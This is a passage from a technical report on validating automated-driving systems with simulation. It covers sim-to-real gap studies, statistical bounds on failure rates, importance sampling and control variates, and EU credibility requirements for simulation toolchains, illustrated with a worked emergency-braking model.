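| Five simulated passes | 14 | 1 |
| Two simulated failures | 3 | 5 |

The simulator was useful for finding unsafe scenarios. Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Only one scenario that passed in simulation was unsafe on the track, a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

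These numbers can't be used to estimate how often a simulated pass is wrong in general, because the researchers ran real tests of only 5 of the nearly 1,270 simulated passes, and three of those were deliberately borderline. Results also varied widely between real runs of the same case. One simulated failure led to two safe runs and two unsafe ones, and the closest distance in one borderline case ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The simulator missed one of six unsafe runs, or one of three failing cases if a case fails whenever any of its runs is unsafe. A developer who tabulates paired simulated and real results therefore has to decide beforehand how many real runs each case gets and what counts as a failure.

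Fremont and colleagues listed several possible causes of the differences:

- satellite positioning errors could put the car in a slightly different starting place
- the simulator modelled the physics of driving incompletely
- a person released the dummy by hand when a countdown ended
- the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator

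To test whether run-to-run variation explained the gap between simulation and track, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run again five times. They measured the worst mismatch between two drives, in metres or seconds. It averaged 5 to 11 between the real drive and its simulations, depending on the run, and 1 to 4 among the simulations themselves, so run-to-run variation was too small to explain the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully account for a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator was good enough to reproduce the car's general behaviour but not to support guarantees about the real car.

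The logs also suggest why the outcomes varied so much. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and going first. When a decision is that close, a small difference in timing can change it.

The experiment used software from January 2019 and one slow manoeuvre, so its percentages don't describe current systems. Its design is still a good model for a paired comparison.

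### Two simulators that disagree

A developer without a test track can at least check whether a second simulator gives the same result. Borg and colleagues did this with their pedestrian-warning system, which alerts the driver but doesn't brake. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

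In each simulator, a search program produced 400 scenarios that ended in a collision or a near miss. The total number of detection failures was similar in both, with the system failing to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one. Only 78 of the 229 failures found in PreScan (34%) were also failures in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC (90%) were also failures in PreScan. Although the two simulators had similar failure rates, a scenario that failed in one often passed in the other.

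Most of the disagreement came from how the car and pedestrian moved. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the two passed far enough apart that there was no near miss. In the other 45, the danger remained but the system detected the pedestrian. In another 38 scenarios, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the same pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. The only clear pattern that held in both simulators was that the system failed at 72 km/h and above.

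Borg and colleagues did no physical tests, so their results don't show which simulator was closer to reality, but they recommended using more than one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) developed this idea into digital siblings, a method that combines results from two general-purpose simulators to predict what would happen in a digital twin, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the pair predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator did alone. That paper's own method scores each candidate scenario in both simulators during the search, instead of merging the results afterwards.

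Agreement between simulators helps weed out failures that only one of them produces, but it is much weaker evidence that a pass is real. The digital twin in the siblings experiment was itself a simulation, and two simulators that use the same dry-road tyre data will both show the car avoiding the van in the rain, even if a real car would hit it.

### What 235 studies measured

Researchers have put more effort into reducing the reality gap than into measuring it. Of the 235 studies in an October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 103 only try to reduce the gap, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both. Fifteen of the 103 contain no real test of whether the reduction worked.

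The survey sorts the main measurements into four families:

| What the researchers compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, or what the software detected in them | 107 |
| How the system drove, such as its speed and path | 96 |
| How the vehicle physically moved, such as its acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use at least two of these families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Most of the studies therefore could not show whether a difference in the images changed the car's behaviour and, in turn, the verdict. Even a study that measures every step may not link the measurements, and the survey could not establish how many studies link them. Only eight studies report how often a system passed, failed or handed back control.

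The studies also cover the six parts unevenly. Eighty-four focus only on sensing errors. Seven work in some way on the car's estimate of its own position, but none treats that estimate as the main source of the gap. In the cut-in, a position error of half a metre was enough to cause a collision.

These counts describe published research since 2018. Large developers may have far better comparisons that they haven't shared, but an outside assessor can't rely on those. Even among the published studies, 80% report no public code, data or other material.

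*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small vehicle and an indoor course to test two driving systems in four ways: with everything simulated, with a real vehicle in a virtual setting, with real and virtual elements mixed, and with everything real. It compared the vehicle's movement, perception and driving behaviour across the four. Replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages can help researchers find where a difference between simulation and reality comes from. However, a small indoor vehicle can't show how a full-size car grips a wet motorway.

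### The same answer from different evidence

Comparisons of real and synthetic sensor data are the most common kind, and they often assume that a synthetic image is a fair substitute for its real counterpart if perception software gives the same answer for both. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, November 2026) tests this assumption. A steering program might follow the lane markings in a real image but arrive at the same angle in the synthetic one because of a pattern in the sky. The synthetic test would then be a poor measure of how well the program follows lanes, even though the answers match.

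The study used 96 images from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, each paired with a frame from a computer-made copy of the same drive. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three perception models then processed the real and synthetic images. One predicted the steering angle, one marked the drivable road and one marked the lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

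To find which pixels most affected the model's output, the researchers searched for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount. They mapped the pixels that changed most, once for the real image and once for the synthetic one, and measured how much the two maps differed.

In 426 of the comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image scored well on appearance and on matching the model's answer, but the model relied on different parts of the scene than it did in the real image. If these scores were unrelated to which parts the model used, about 13.5% of comparisons would show this pattern by chance. Good scores on the usual checks were therefore almost no help in judging whether the model was using the same parts of the scene. On average, the model relied less on roadside features such as poles, traffic lights and vegetation in the synthetic images than in the real ones.

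To test whether the maps were just noise, the researchers planted a known cue. They trained one copy of the steering model to read the answer from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 new images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The decisive pixels were concentrated in the patch at 3.5 times the chance level for the copy that read it, and at 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. The method can therefore detect a wrong reason behind a right answer, at least for steering. A similar check did not work for the other two models.

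The researchers ranked the images against one another, so the 14.8% is not a rate of dangerous errors, and a "good" score could still be poor in absolute terms. The drivable areas that the model marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only about 45% on average. Three of the ten generators also produced badly distorted images, but leaving them out did not make the usual checks a better guide. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different method of finding decisive pixels, the results matched closely for the drivable road but hardly at all for steering or lane lines.

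The experiment also tested only single images, with no real or simulated driving, so it doesn't show that a shift in evidence leads to a crash. Safaei and colleagues say that a good score does not prove safety. They propose using the method to pick out suspicious images for closer inspection, which seems the right use for it.

### When the test track is also a model

A paired test treats the physical result as correct. This is reasonable for a dry road, but rain on a test track usually comes from nozzles. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) examines how closely such rain resembles natural rain.

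Researchers measured the spray at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, with the spray system on a single setting labelled "drizzle". They compared it with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain they had collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. They also had 728 sets of sensor recordings made in real rain. They used the same type of lidar and a dummy 20 metres away both for those recordings and under the spray.

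The control panel setting was a poor measure of the rain. Average intensity ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour, depending on which line a car took through the same small area. The spray also contained too many small, slow drops. Larger drops fall faster in natural rain, but this relationship was weak in parts of the spray.

No single measurement was enough to identify the best place to test. The two wettest lines had the least realistic drops. On the line with the most realistic drops, the lidar picked up more points on the dummy than it did in real rain of similar intensity, so a developer who tested there could conclude that its lidar copes with rain better than it does. The researchers preferred two other lines, with rain equivalent to about 8 and 12 millimetres per hour, although even these scored below 0.5 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match.

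The study covered only one facility on one setting, and the natural rain in the comparison reached only 20 millimetres per hour, so it can't show how well nozzles imitate a cloudburst. But Xia and colleagues cite measurements from two other facilities that suggest a similar problem in heavier rain. A setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31 at CARISSMA in Germany, and a setting of 175 produced about 139 at PAVIN in France.

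A car that passes at the German facility's highest measured setting has therefore shown that it can handle 31 millimetres of rain per hour, even if the test report says 50. The error can also spread to the simulator. If an engineer adjusts the simulated rain until the lidar readings match those from the track, and labels it 50 millimetres per hour, every simulated test in heavy rain will be too easy. The simulator and track results will then match, but a car that passes both tests may still fail in a real downpour.

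## Why more simulated runs do not settle the matter

If a developer makes the simulated rain too light, a million runs of a cut-in on a wet road can all give the same wrong answer. Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from having too few runs.

More simulated runs reduce sampling error but not model error. Sampling error is the chance variation in results from a limited number of runs. If 10 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 1%, but the next 1,000 might easily contain 7 crashes or 13. The typical error is about 0.3 percentage points, and with a hundred times as many runs it falls to 0.03. Model error is the difference between the crash rate the simulator would settle on after endless runs and the rate on the road. It comes from inaccuracies in how the simulator models tyres, rain, sensors and drivers, and it stays the same until somebody improves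 those models.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example that contains both errors. A car drives 500 randomly chosen scenarios on real roads and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated runs it has 45, a rate of 2.25%. The target is at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83%.

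The researchers first try more runs. With 102 near misses in 4,000 simulated runs, the confidence rises to 91%, partly because the simulated rate happens to be higher this time, at 2.55%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulated runs would have given only about 85% confidence, because 500 real runs are too few to estimate the real rate precisely. They then improve the simulator, and 2,000 runs of the new version, with 58 near misses, are just enough to reach 95%.

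50,000 runs put the improved simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, but this narrow range applies only to the simulator. The road tests gave a rate of 3.4%, which lies outside it, and with only 500 road runs the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 5%. Lambertenghi and colleagues want developers to report the variation within a simulation separately from the uncertainty about how well it matches reality.

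The example works because near misses are common in it. Suppose the failure of interest happens in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios. Then 500 real runs will contain no failures 99.5% of the time, and a simulator in which cars never crash will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn of this problem. If the simulator and the real runs disagree, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the sample, but they can also match because both missed the same rare failures.

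### A bound that more runs barely move

A simple formula shows how the two errors combine when a car has passed every simulated test. Let *u* be the share of real situations that the simulator omits or misrepresents, counted by how often the car would meet them. In the remaining share, 1 − *u*, simulated results are correct. The real failure rate is then

(1 − *u*) × (failure rate where the simulator is right) + *u* × (failure rate everywhere else).

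The simulated runs provide information only about the first rate. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and by the same calculation as for RAND's mileage, this drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Nobody knows the second rate, but it can't be higher than 1, which would mean that the car fails every time. So after *n* failure-free runs, with 95% confidence,

real failure rate ≤ (1 − *u*)(3/*n*) + *u*.

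Suppose the simulator is wrong about only one real situation in 10,000, so that *u* = 0.0001.

| Simulated runs without failure | Part due to sampling, per million | Upper bound on real failures, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 999.9 | 1,099.9 |
| 30,000 | 99.99 | 199.99 |
| 3 million | 1.00 | 101.00 |
| 300 million | 0.01 | 100.01 |

The first few thousand runs are very useful, but going from 3 million to 300 million takes a hundred times as much computing and lowers the bound by only about 1%. The developer could have achieved the same by reducing *u* by 1% with no extra runs. For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet ten cut-ins a day, a rate of 100 per million would mean one failure a day.

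*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) relies on a more general inequality of the same kind. The average costs in two worlds differ by at most the largest possible cost multiplied by the total variation distance between the worlds, which measures how differently they distribute probability. If a failure has a cost of 1 and a pass has a cost of 0, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by no more than that distance. In the paper's setting, the difference between the simulator and the real world increases the amount of data needed only when the simulator is optimistic, as a dry-road tyre model is in the rain.

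The bound with *u* depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent, and where the simulator is right, they include each kind of situation as often as real driving does.
- The developer notices every failure.
- The software stays the same throughout.
- The true value of *u* is no larger than the one in the formula.

The second, easily overlooked assumption is that whatever checks the results never mistakes a failure for a success. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 failure-free tests, which support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence only if this assumption holds. A simulator that scores a light side-swipe as a pass violates it, however many tests it runs.

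The last assumption causes the most trouble, because no number of simulated runs can measure *u*. To show by direct comparison that *u* is at most 0.0001, again with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 randomly chosen real situations in which the simulator gave the right result every time. If the car got through those situations without failing, the developer could conclude that its failure rate is at most 0.0001 without using the simulator. Simulation starts to save real-world testing when the developer can use one set of comparisons for many versions of the software. That is reasonable for errors in how the simulator models tyres or rain, but less so for errors that affect only some versions, such as a small delay.

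The bound may be too pessimistic, since a car is unlikely to fail in every situation that its simulator gets wrong. If it failed in 1 of 100 of them, the *u* term would shrink from 100 per million to 1 per million, and going from 3 million runs to 300 million would roughly halve the bound. But the developer can't get the figure of 1 in 100 from the simulator. It has to come from real tests or from a good argument that the omitted situations are mostly harmless.

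### Deciding when to stop

Developers often decide when to stop testing by measuring coverage, such as the share of all combinations of speed, gap and weather that they have tried. Zhao and colleagues object that full coverage doesn't reveal the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. A developer who has run all 1,920 cut-ins once has covered the whole list but still doesn't know how often the car will crash in traffic. They argue that developers should decide when to stop based on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, and that any estimate of this risk has to include the uncertainty that the simulator adds.

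*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise even when no component is broken. One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. The developer sets the highest acceptable rate of such events, *A*, and the chance *α* of passing a system that exceeds it. As in RAND's calculation, the test can stop after a distance of −ln(*α*)/*A* if no event occurs, which is about 3/*A* for *α* = 5% and 4.6/*A* for *α* = 1%.

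If the car brakes needlessly even once before the end, it fails the test. The developer can't then extend the test, because a second chance makes it easier for a bad system to pass by luck. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the developer responds to a single event by extending the test to 4.74/*A*, the right distance for a test that allowed one event from the start, the system's overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. The temptation to extend is greater in simulation, where driving further takes almost no effort. A developer can also fix each fault and rerun the same scenarios until the car passes them all, but a clean record then shows only that the car can handle those scenarios.

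Sequential tests let the developer check results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Betschinske and colleagues found that this helps mainly when some events occur, because the test doesn't have to restart after each one. It rarely shortens the minimum distance. To do so at 99% confidence, the best-known version would have to reject good systems more than 92% of the time. Bayesian methods can use what the developer learned from earlier vehicles, but there is no agreed way to turn that knowledge into numbers, and a small software change may make it outdated.

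The researchers assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace it. They acknowledge that some of their ratings are matters of judgement, but the obstacles are specific. For example, replaying recorded drives can avoid the need for a new road test when only the software has changed, but a new camera or a different mounting position changes what the car would have recorded.

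One of the ten methods, extreme value analysis, looks promising for rare events because it uses near misses. The developer records how close the car comes to a collision, fits a curve to the closest cases, and extends the curve to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. In several studies, this required much less driving than waiting for collisions, but the estimate depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. If the measurements come from a simulator, the simulator's errors also affect the estimate.

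### Failures that a search provokes

Software can find dangerous scenarios much faster than chance would. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a program that searched for increasingly dangerous scenarios, choosing each new one based on the results of earlier ones. On a simulated two-lane highway, it found the different kinds of failure with between a tenth and a hundredth of the runs needed to test a complete grid of combinations.

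The share of failures in such a search is a poor measure of how often the car will fail in traffic, because the program searches for failures. A better search would raise the share even if the car stayed the same. To estimate the real rate, the developer has to weight each kind of scenario by its exposure, meaning how often it occurs in real driving. Here is an invented set of 20,000 simulated cut-ins.

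| Kind of cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Simulated runs | Failures | Contribution per million real cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap | 97.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium gap | 2% | 4,000 | 4 | 20 |
| Short gap, dry road | 0.09% | 5,000 | 50 | 9 |
| Short gap, wet road | 0.01% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

The car failed in 2,054 of the 20,000 simulated runs, or about 10%, but its estimated failure rate in traffic is 49 per million cut-ins. The estimate multiplies the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of real cut-ins, then adds the results. For example, the car failed in 20% of the runs on the wet road, and such cut-ins make up 0.01% of real cut-ins, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.0001, or 20 per million.

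The estimate in the table also leaves out the uncertainty about long-gap cut-ins. A thousand long-gap runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Because long gaps are so common, a rate that high would add about 2,900 failures per million, some sixty times the whole estimate. To bring that uncertainty below 10 per million, the developer would need about 290,000 failure-free runs of these cut-ins, which are the easiest in the set. Concentrating on dangerous scenarios is efficient only if there are other good reasons to think the car handles the easy ones.

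Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual runs. The developer draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real driving, then multiplies each result by the scenario's probability in real driving divided by its probability in the test. Wet cut-ins with a short gap make up 0.01% of real cut-ins but half of the simulated ones, so each counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a run. The 2,000 failures therefore count as 0.4 failures, and dividing by 20,000 runs gives 20 per million again. Drawing cut-ins at their real-world frequencies would have taken about 100 million runs to produce 2,000 such failures.

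The correction gives the right answer on average if the weights are right and the test has some chance of producing every scenario that could fail. If a search never includes a motorcycle, its results can't show how the system handles one, however carefully the developer weights them. The weights are also hard to get right. If short gaps on wet roads were really 0.05% of cut-ins, perhaps because the developer collected its traffic data in a dry region, the estimate would rise from 49 per million to 129. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for cases where the test mix differs from the real one, but calculating it still requires information about both mixes.

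In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues note that importance sampling can give biased guarantees because the real mix of environments is hard to model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines another risk, data that lack detail. It considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and shows that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

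Even perfect weights correct only the mix of scenarios. If the simulated tyres grip a wet road too well, the failure rate of 20% in the last row is wrong, and importance sampling will give a precise estimate based on the wrong figure.

A developer can use a search without weights if the aim is only to find and fix faults. But Zhao and colleagues show that such a search doesn't always make a car safer than random testing would. They cite an old study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every week.

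Running the same number of tests on each kind of scenario can be better or worse at finding a fault than sampling real driving at random, depending on how common the faulty kind is. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 real scenarios, all of them within one of 50 kinds, and the developer can run 1,000 tests. A random sample of real driving will miss the fault 37% of the time. Dividing the tests equally gives each kind 20. If the faulty kind makes up 0.2% of driving, half of its scenarios trigger the fault, and 20 tests will almost certainly find it. If the faulty kind makes up 20% of driving, only 1 in 200 of its scenarios triggers the fault, and 20 tests will miss it 90% of the time.

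### A few real tests and many simulated ones

Simulation can still help estimate real failure rates, even if the developer doesn't trust the simulator. A small number of real tests can measure the simulator's errors, and the simulator can then help make the estimate of the real failure rate more precise.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, an old statistical technique. Suppose a car makes 100 real drives through junctions, and its closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 metres. The developer rebuilds the same 100 drives in the simulator, where the average is 12 metres. Thousands of other simulated drives, drawn from the same mix of conditions, average 11.5 metres. The 100 drives seem to have been slightly easier than usual, so the developer subtracts the half-metre difference from the real average, which lowers it to 9.5 metres.

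The simulator in this example is 2 metres too generous, but that does no harm. The error is in both simulated averages, so it disappears when the developer subtracts one from the other. The general formula is

estimate = real average − *β* × (simulated average for the same drives − simulated average for all drives),

where *β* determines how strongly to correct. It was 1 in the example, and the best value depends on how closely the simulated and real results move together.

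Let *r* be the correlation between them, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. Write *s* for the spread (standard deviation) of the real results and *t* for that of the simulated ones. If the developer knows the overall simulated average exactly, the variance of a single corrected result is

*s*² − 2*βrst* + *β*²*t*².

This is smallest when *β* = *rs*/*t*, where it equals (1 − *r*²)*s*². The variance of the estimate therefore falls to 1 − *r*² times its former value.

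With *r* = 0.5, the variance falls to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 of its original value, so 100 real drives are worth about 133. With *r* = 0.9, it falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and 100 real drives are worth about 526. A simulator therefore has to be very good to save much real testing. The saving is smaller when the number of simulated drives is limited. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulated drives, the variance falls to 1 − *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*).

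Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives that an advanced simulator had reconstructed. They used 138 drives through junctions and 781 extra simulated ones to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives. More simulated runs would have helped here, since an unlimited number could have cut the variance by 99%.

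The results were very different for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a set speed. The correlation between its simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one increased the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up a quarter of the 200 real tests, and the variance still fell by only about 6%.

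Correlations also tend to be lower for pass-or-fail verdicts than for distances. In the previous section's invented table of 200 paired tests, the correlation between the verdicts is 0.46, so even unlimited simulated runs would reduce the variance by only 21%.

Other methods offer firmer guarantees. Badithela and colleagues combined paired real and simulated trials of a robot arm, using a method that gives valid confidence intervals even for small samples, and needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials. In one case, the simulator was so far from reality that it gave no benefit.

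*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that does not use paired tests. For each possible failure rate, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that rate before every real test. The tester uses simulations to choose the bets, but only the real outcomes determine whether they win. When the stake reaches 20, the tester rules that rate out. If the rate is the true one, the bets do not favor the tester, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop or extend testing at any time without weakening this guarantee, and a poor simulator only makes the result less precise. In trials on artificial data and real robots, the resulting intervals for the failure rate were on average about half as wide as those from other methods.

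These methods are convincing for average performance but help much less with very rare failures. Even if a simulator somehow achieved a correlation of 0.9 for deaths, measuring the death rate would still take about 1.7 billion miles, down from the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If none of *n* real tests fails, even the best possible bets can't rule out failure rates below about 3/*n*, and simulated runs don't count toward *n*. Luo and colleagues say that Sim2Val estimates averages and that measuring the worst cases is a separate task.

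### Why hazardous situations yield the fewest pairs

Each pair needs a real event, and dangerous events are rare. If 1 in 10,000 cut-ins combines a short gap with a wet road, only a large fleet could record the roughly 1.4 million cut-ins needed to collect 138 such cases, the number Luo and colleagues had for junctions.

When a hazard occurs in a test drive, the safety driver may brake before the automated system has finished responding. The log then shows only the start of the system's response, without a real outcome. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for an automatic monitor. If it intervenes and nothing bad happens, the engineers still don't know whether the intervention was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. That reconstruction depends on a model, so the real record used for comparison with the simulation becomes partly simulated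 itself.

Pairs of real and simulated results also go out of date when the software changes. The developer can simulate the new version in the same situation as an earlier near miss, but can't rerun the real event with it. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a model on older software versions, other cities and unmatched simulations, and using its predictions in place of paired simulated results. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The method still needs some real results for the current system, drawn from the conditions in which it will be used, so it can't supply evidence about a hazard that the current system has never met.

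A correlation measured in ordinary driving can't replace pairs of simulated and real tests from dangerous situations, because one bad match in the rain among 10,000 cut-ins would hardly change the correlation. Staging hazards on a track produces such pairs directly but slowly. The pedestrian experiment with the Lincoln took a day for seven scenarios. Staging also violates Sim2Val's assumption that the tests are a random sample of the driving the car will do. The developer can correct for this by weighting each staged test by how often its hazard occurs on real roads, but only with reliable records of that frequency.

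## How a simulator is shown to be credible

Paired tests can correct an average, but an approval authority must also decide whether to accept thousands of simulated results that nobody will repeat on a road or track. For that, it needs evidence that the simulation toolchain, the set of linked models and programs that produces the results, is credible. A toolchain is credible when trust in it is justified for one stated use, within stated limits.

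Two of the main checks on a simulator are verification, which determines whether the engineers built the model they specified, and validation, which determines how closely that model matches the real world for its intended use. If the specification calls for dry-road tyre data and the programmer follows it correctly, the model passes verification, but it would still fail validation for use on wet roads.

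The European Commission sets out its credibility assessment in Part 4 of Annex III to the 2022 regulation, and the March 2026 amendment left that part unchanged. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that validation alone can't justify full trust in a simulator, because it covers a limited range of conditions and the real data for it are hard to get. The authority therefore also looks at how the manufacturer built the tools and who uses them. The Commission names five properties to investigate.

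| Property | Question | In a test of emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the tools do, and what are the risks? | They calculate how close the car gets to the van, and an error could hide a crash |
| Accuracy | How well do they reproduce real data? | Simulated and measured braking distances should agree |
| Correctness | How sound are the data and algorithms? | The program should solve the braking equations properly |
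| Usability | What training and experience do people need? | Users should know that the model doesn't cover snow |
| Fitness for purpose | Do the tools suit the ODD and the assessment? | If the ODD includes wet motorways, so must the tyre model |

### A braking model and its paperwork

A small model of emergency braking is enough to follow the assessment from start to finish. It generalises the earlier calculation. With a closing speed *v*, a brake delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the gap shrinks before the car matches the van's speed by

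*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

In the wet cut-in, *v* = 8, *t* = 0.5 and *a* = 4, so *D* = 4 + 8 = 12 metres. The manufacturer wants to use the model for cut-ins on dry and wet motorways, at closing speeds up to 12 metres per second. The measurements and tolerances below are invented.

The first requirement is to manage releases, because simulators change as often as driving software does. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to describe the changes in each release, record the internal review that accepted it, and store every version that produced data for certification. Engineers must be able to trace each result to its version. If they discovered that release 3.1 used the wrong tyre file for wet roads, they could then identify which of the 960 wet-road cut-ins, out of 1,920 simulated, came from that release. If a model contains random elements, engineers must also be able to rerun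 it exactly, so that they can reproduce and study a single strange crash.

The next factor is the competence of two teams, the one that validates the toolchain and the one that runs tests with it. Someone who doesn't know the model's limits might use it beyond them, at a closing speed of 20 metres per second for example, and get a plausible answer. The manufacturer has to show how it applies a quality management standard, such as ISO 9001, to its simulation staff. The authority's role is unclear. It "may not substitute its judgment" on the teams' competence "with that of the manufacturer". Taken literally, this forbids the authority to adopt the manufacturer's opinion as its own, but the drafters may have meant that it can't overrule the manufacturer.

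The manufacturer must also document the source and quality of its data and how engineers used them to calibrate the model, which means adjusting its parameters until it fits the data. Here the engineers brake the real car twelve times on a wet track and settle on *a* = 4. Ciuffo and colleagues note that a model can't be more faithful than the measurements behind it. They also advise validating the model in scenarios other than those used for calibration, since a model tuned to twelve stops will match those twelve.

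The formula for *D* assumes that the road is level, the van's speed is constant, and the brakes reach full force instantly. The European Commission wants the manufacturer to justify such assumptions and explain the limits they impose. It also wants the manufacturer to justify the tolerance, meaning how far simulation and reality may differ. In the example, the manufacturer allows an average error of 0.6 metres in *D*.

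The Commission bases how much scrutiny a model needs on how badly people could be hurt if the model is wrong and how strongly its results influence the assessment. The tyre model clearly needs full scrutiny, while a model of the battery's charge during a five-second cut-in may need none. The assessor decides borderline cases.

### Checking the program

A working simulator can't rely on the formula for *D*, because in traffic the van may change speed at any moment. Instead it advances in small time steps, which introduces an error of its own. The European Commission therefore divides verification into three parts: checking the code for flaws, estimating the numerical error that remains in correct code, and finding out which inputs affect the results most.

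The formula is useful for the first two because it gives the exact answer in the simplest case. Suppose the program uses steps of 0.1 seconds and moves the car in each step at the speed it has when the step ends. While the car is braking, that speed is always slightly too low, so the program gives *D* = 11.6 metres instead of 12. With steps of 0.01 seconds it gives 11.96. The error is half the closing speed multiplied by the length of the step, so making the step ten times shorter should make the error ten times smaller. The results match this, which is good evidence that the programmer coded the method correctly.

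The Commission requires numerical errors to be small enough not to affect validation. An error of 0.4 metres would use up two-thirds of the 0.6-metre tolerance. It would also make the car look safer than it is, because the simulated car would stop closing on the van sooner than it should. The manufacturer must also search widely for combinations of inputs that make the model unstable or unrealistic.

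Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input changes. For the braking model at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the effects on *D* are these:

| Change | Wet road (*a* = 4) | Dry road (*a* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking 10% weaker | +0.89 m | +0.44 m |
| Delay 10% longer | +0.40 m | +0.40 m |
| Closing speed 10% higher | +2.08 m | +1.24 m |

Local sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs around a single starting point, so it can miss how their importance changes under other conditions. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness. On the dry road, braking strength and delay look about equally important, but on the wet road, braking strength matters more than twice as much. An engineer who analysed only dry conditions would therefore put too little effort into measuring wet grip. The advantage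 of local analysis is that it needs few runs, only 21 for a model with 20 parameters. The Morris method repeats the exercise from randomly chosen starting points, and needs 210 runs for ten of them. It ranks the parameters but doesn't measure precisely how they interact. Sobol indices divide the variation in the output among the parameters and their interactions, but they need around 22,000 runs if the sample size is 1,000.

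### Comparing the model with the track

For validation, the engineers brake the car ten more times on the wet track at a closing speed of 8 metres per second. The model predicts 12 metres each time. The measured distances range from 11.7 to 12.9 metres and average 12.3, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The average error is 0.3 metres, half the tolerance, so the model passes.

The manufacturer also chooses what to measure and how to compare it. The European Commission suggests metrics such as detection rates, speeds and positions over time, time to collision, and the moment braking starts. Ciuffo and colleagues list statistical measures for the comparison, but some of these would be poor choices on their own.

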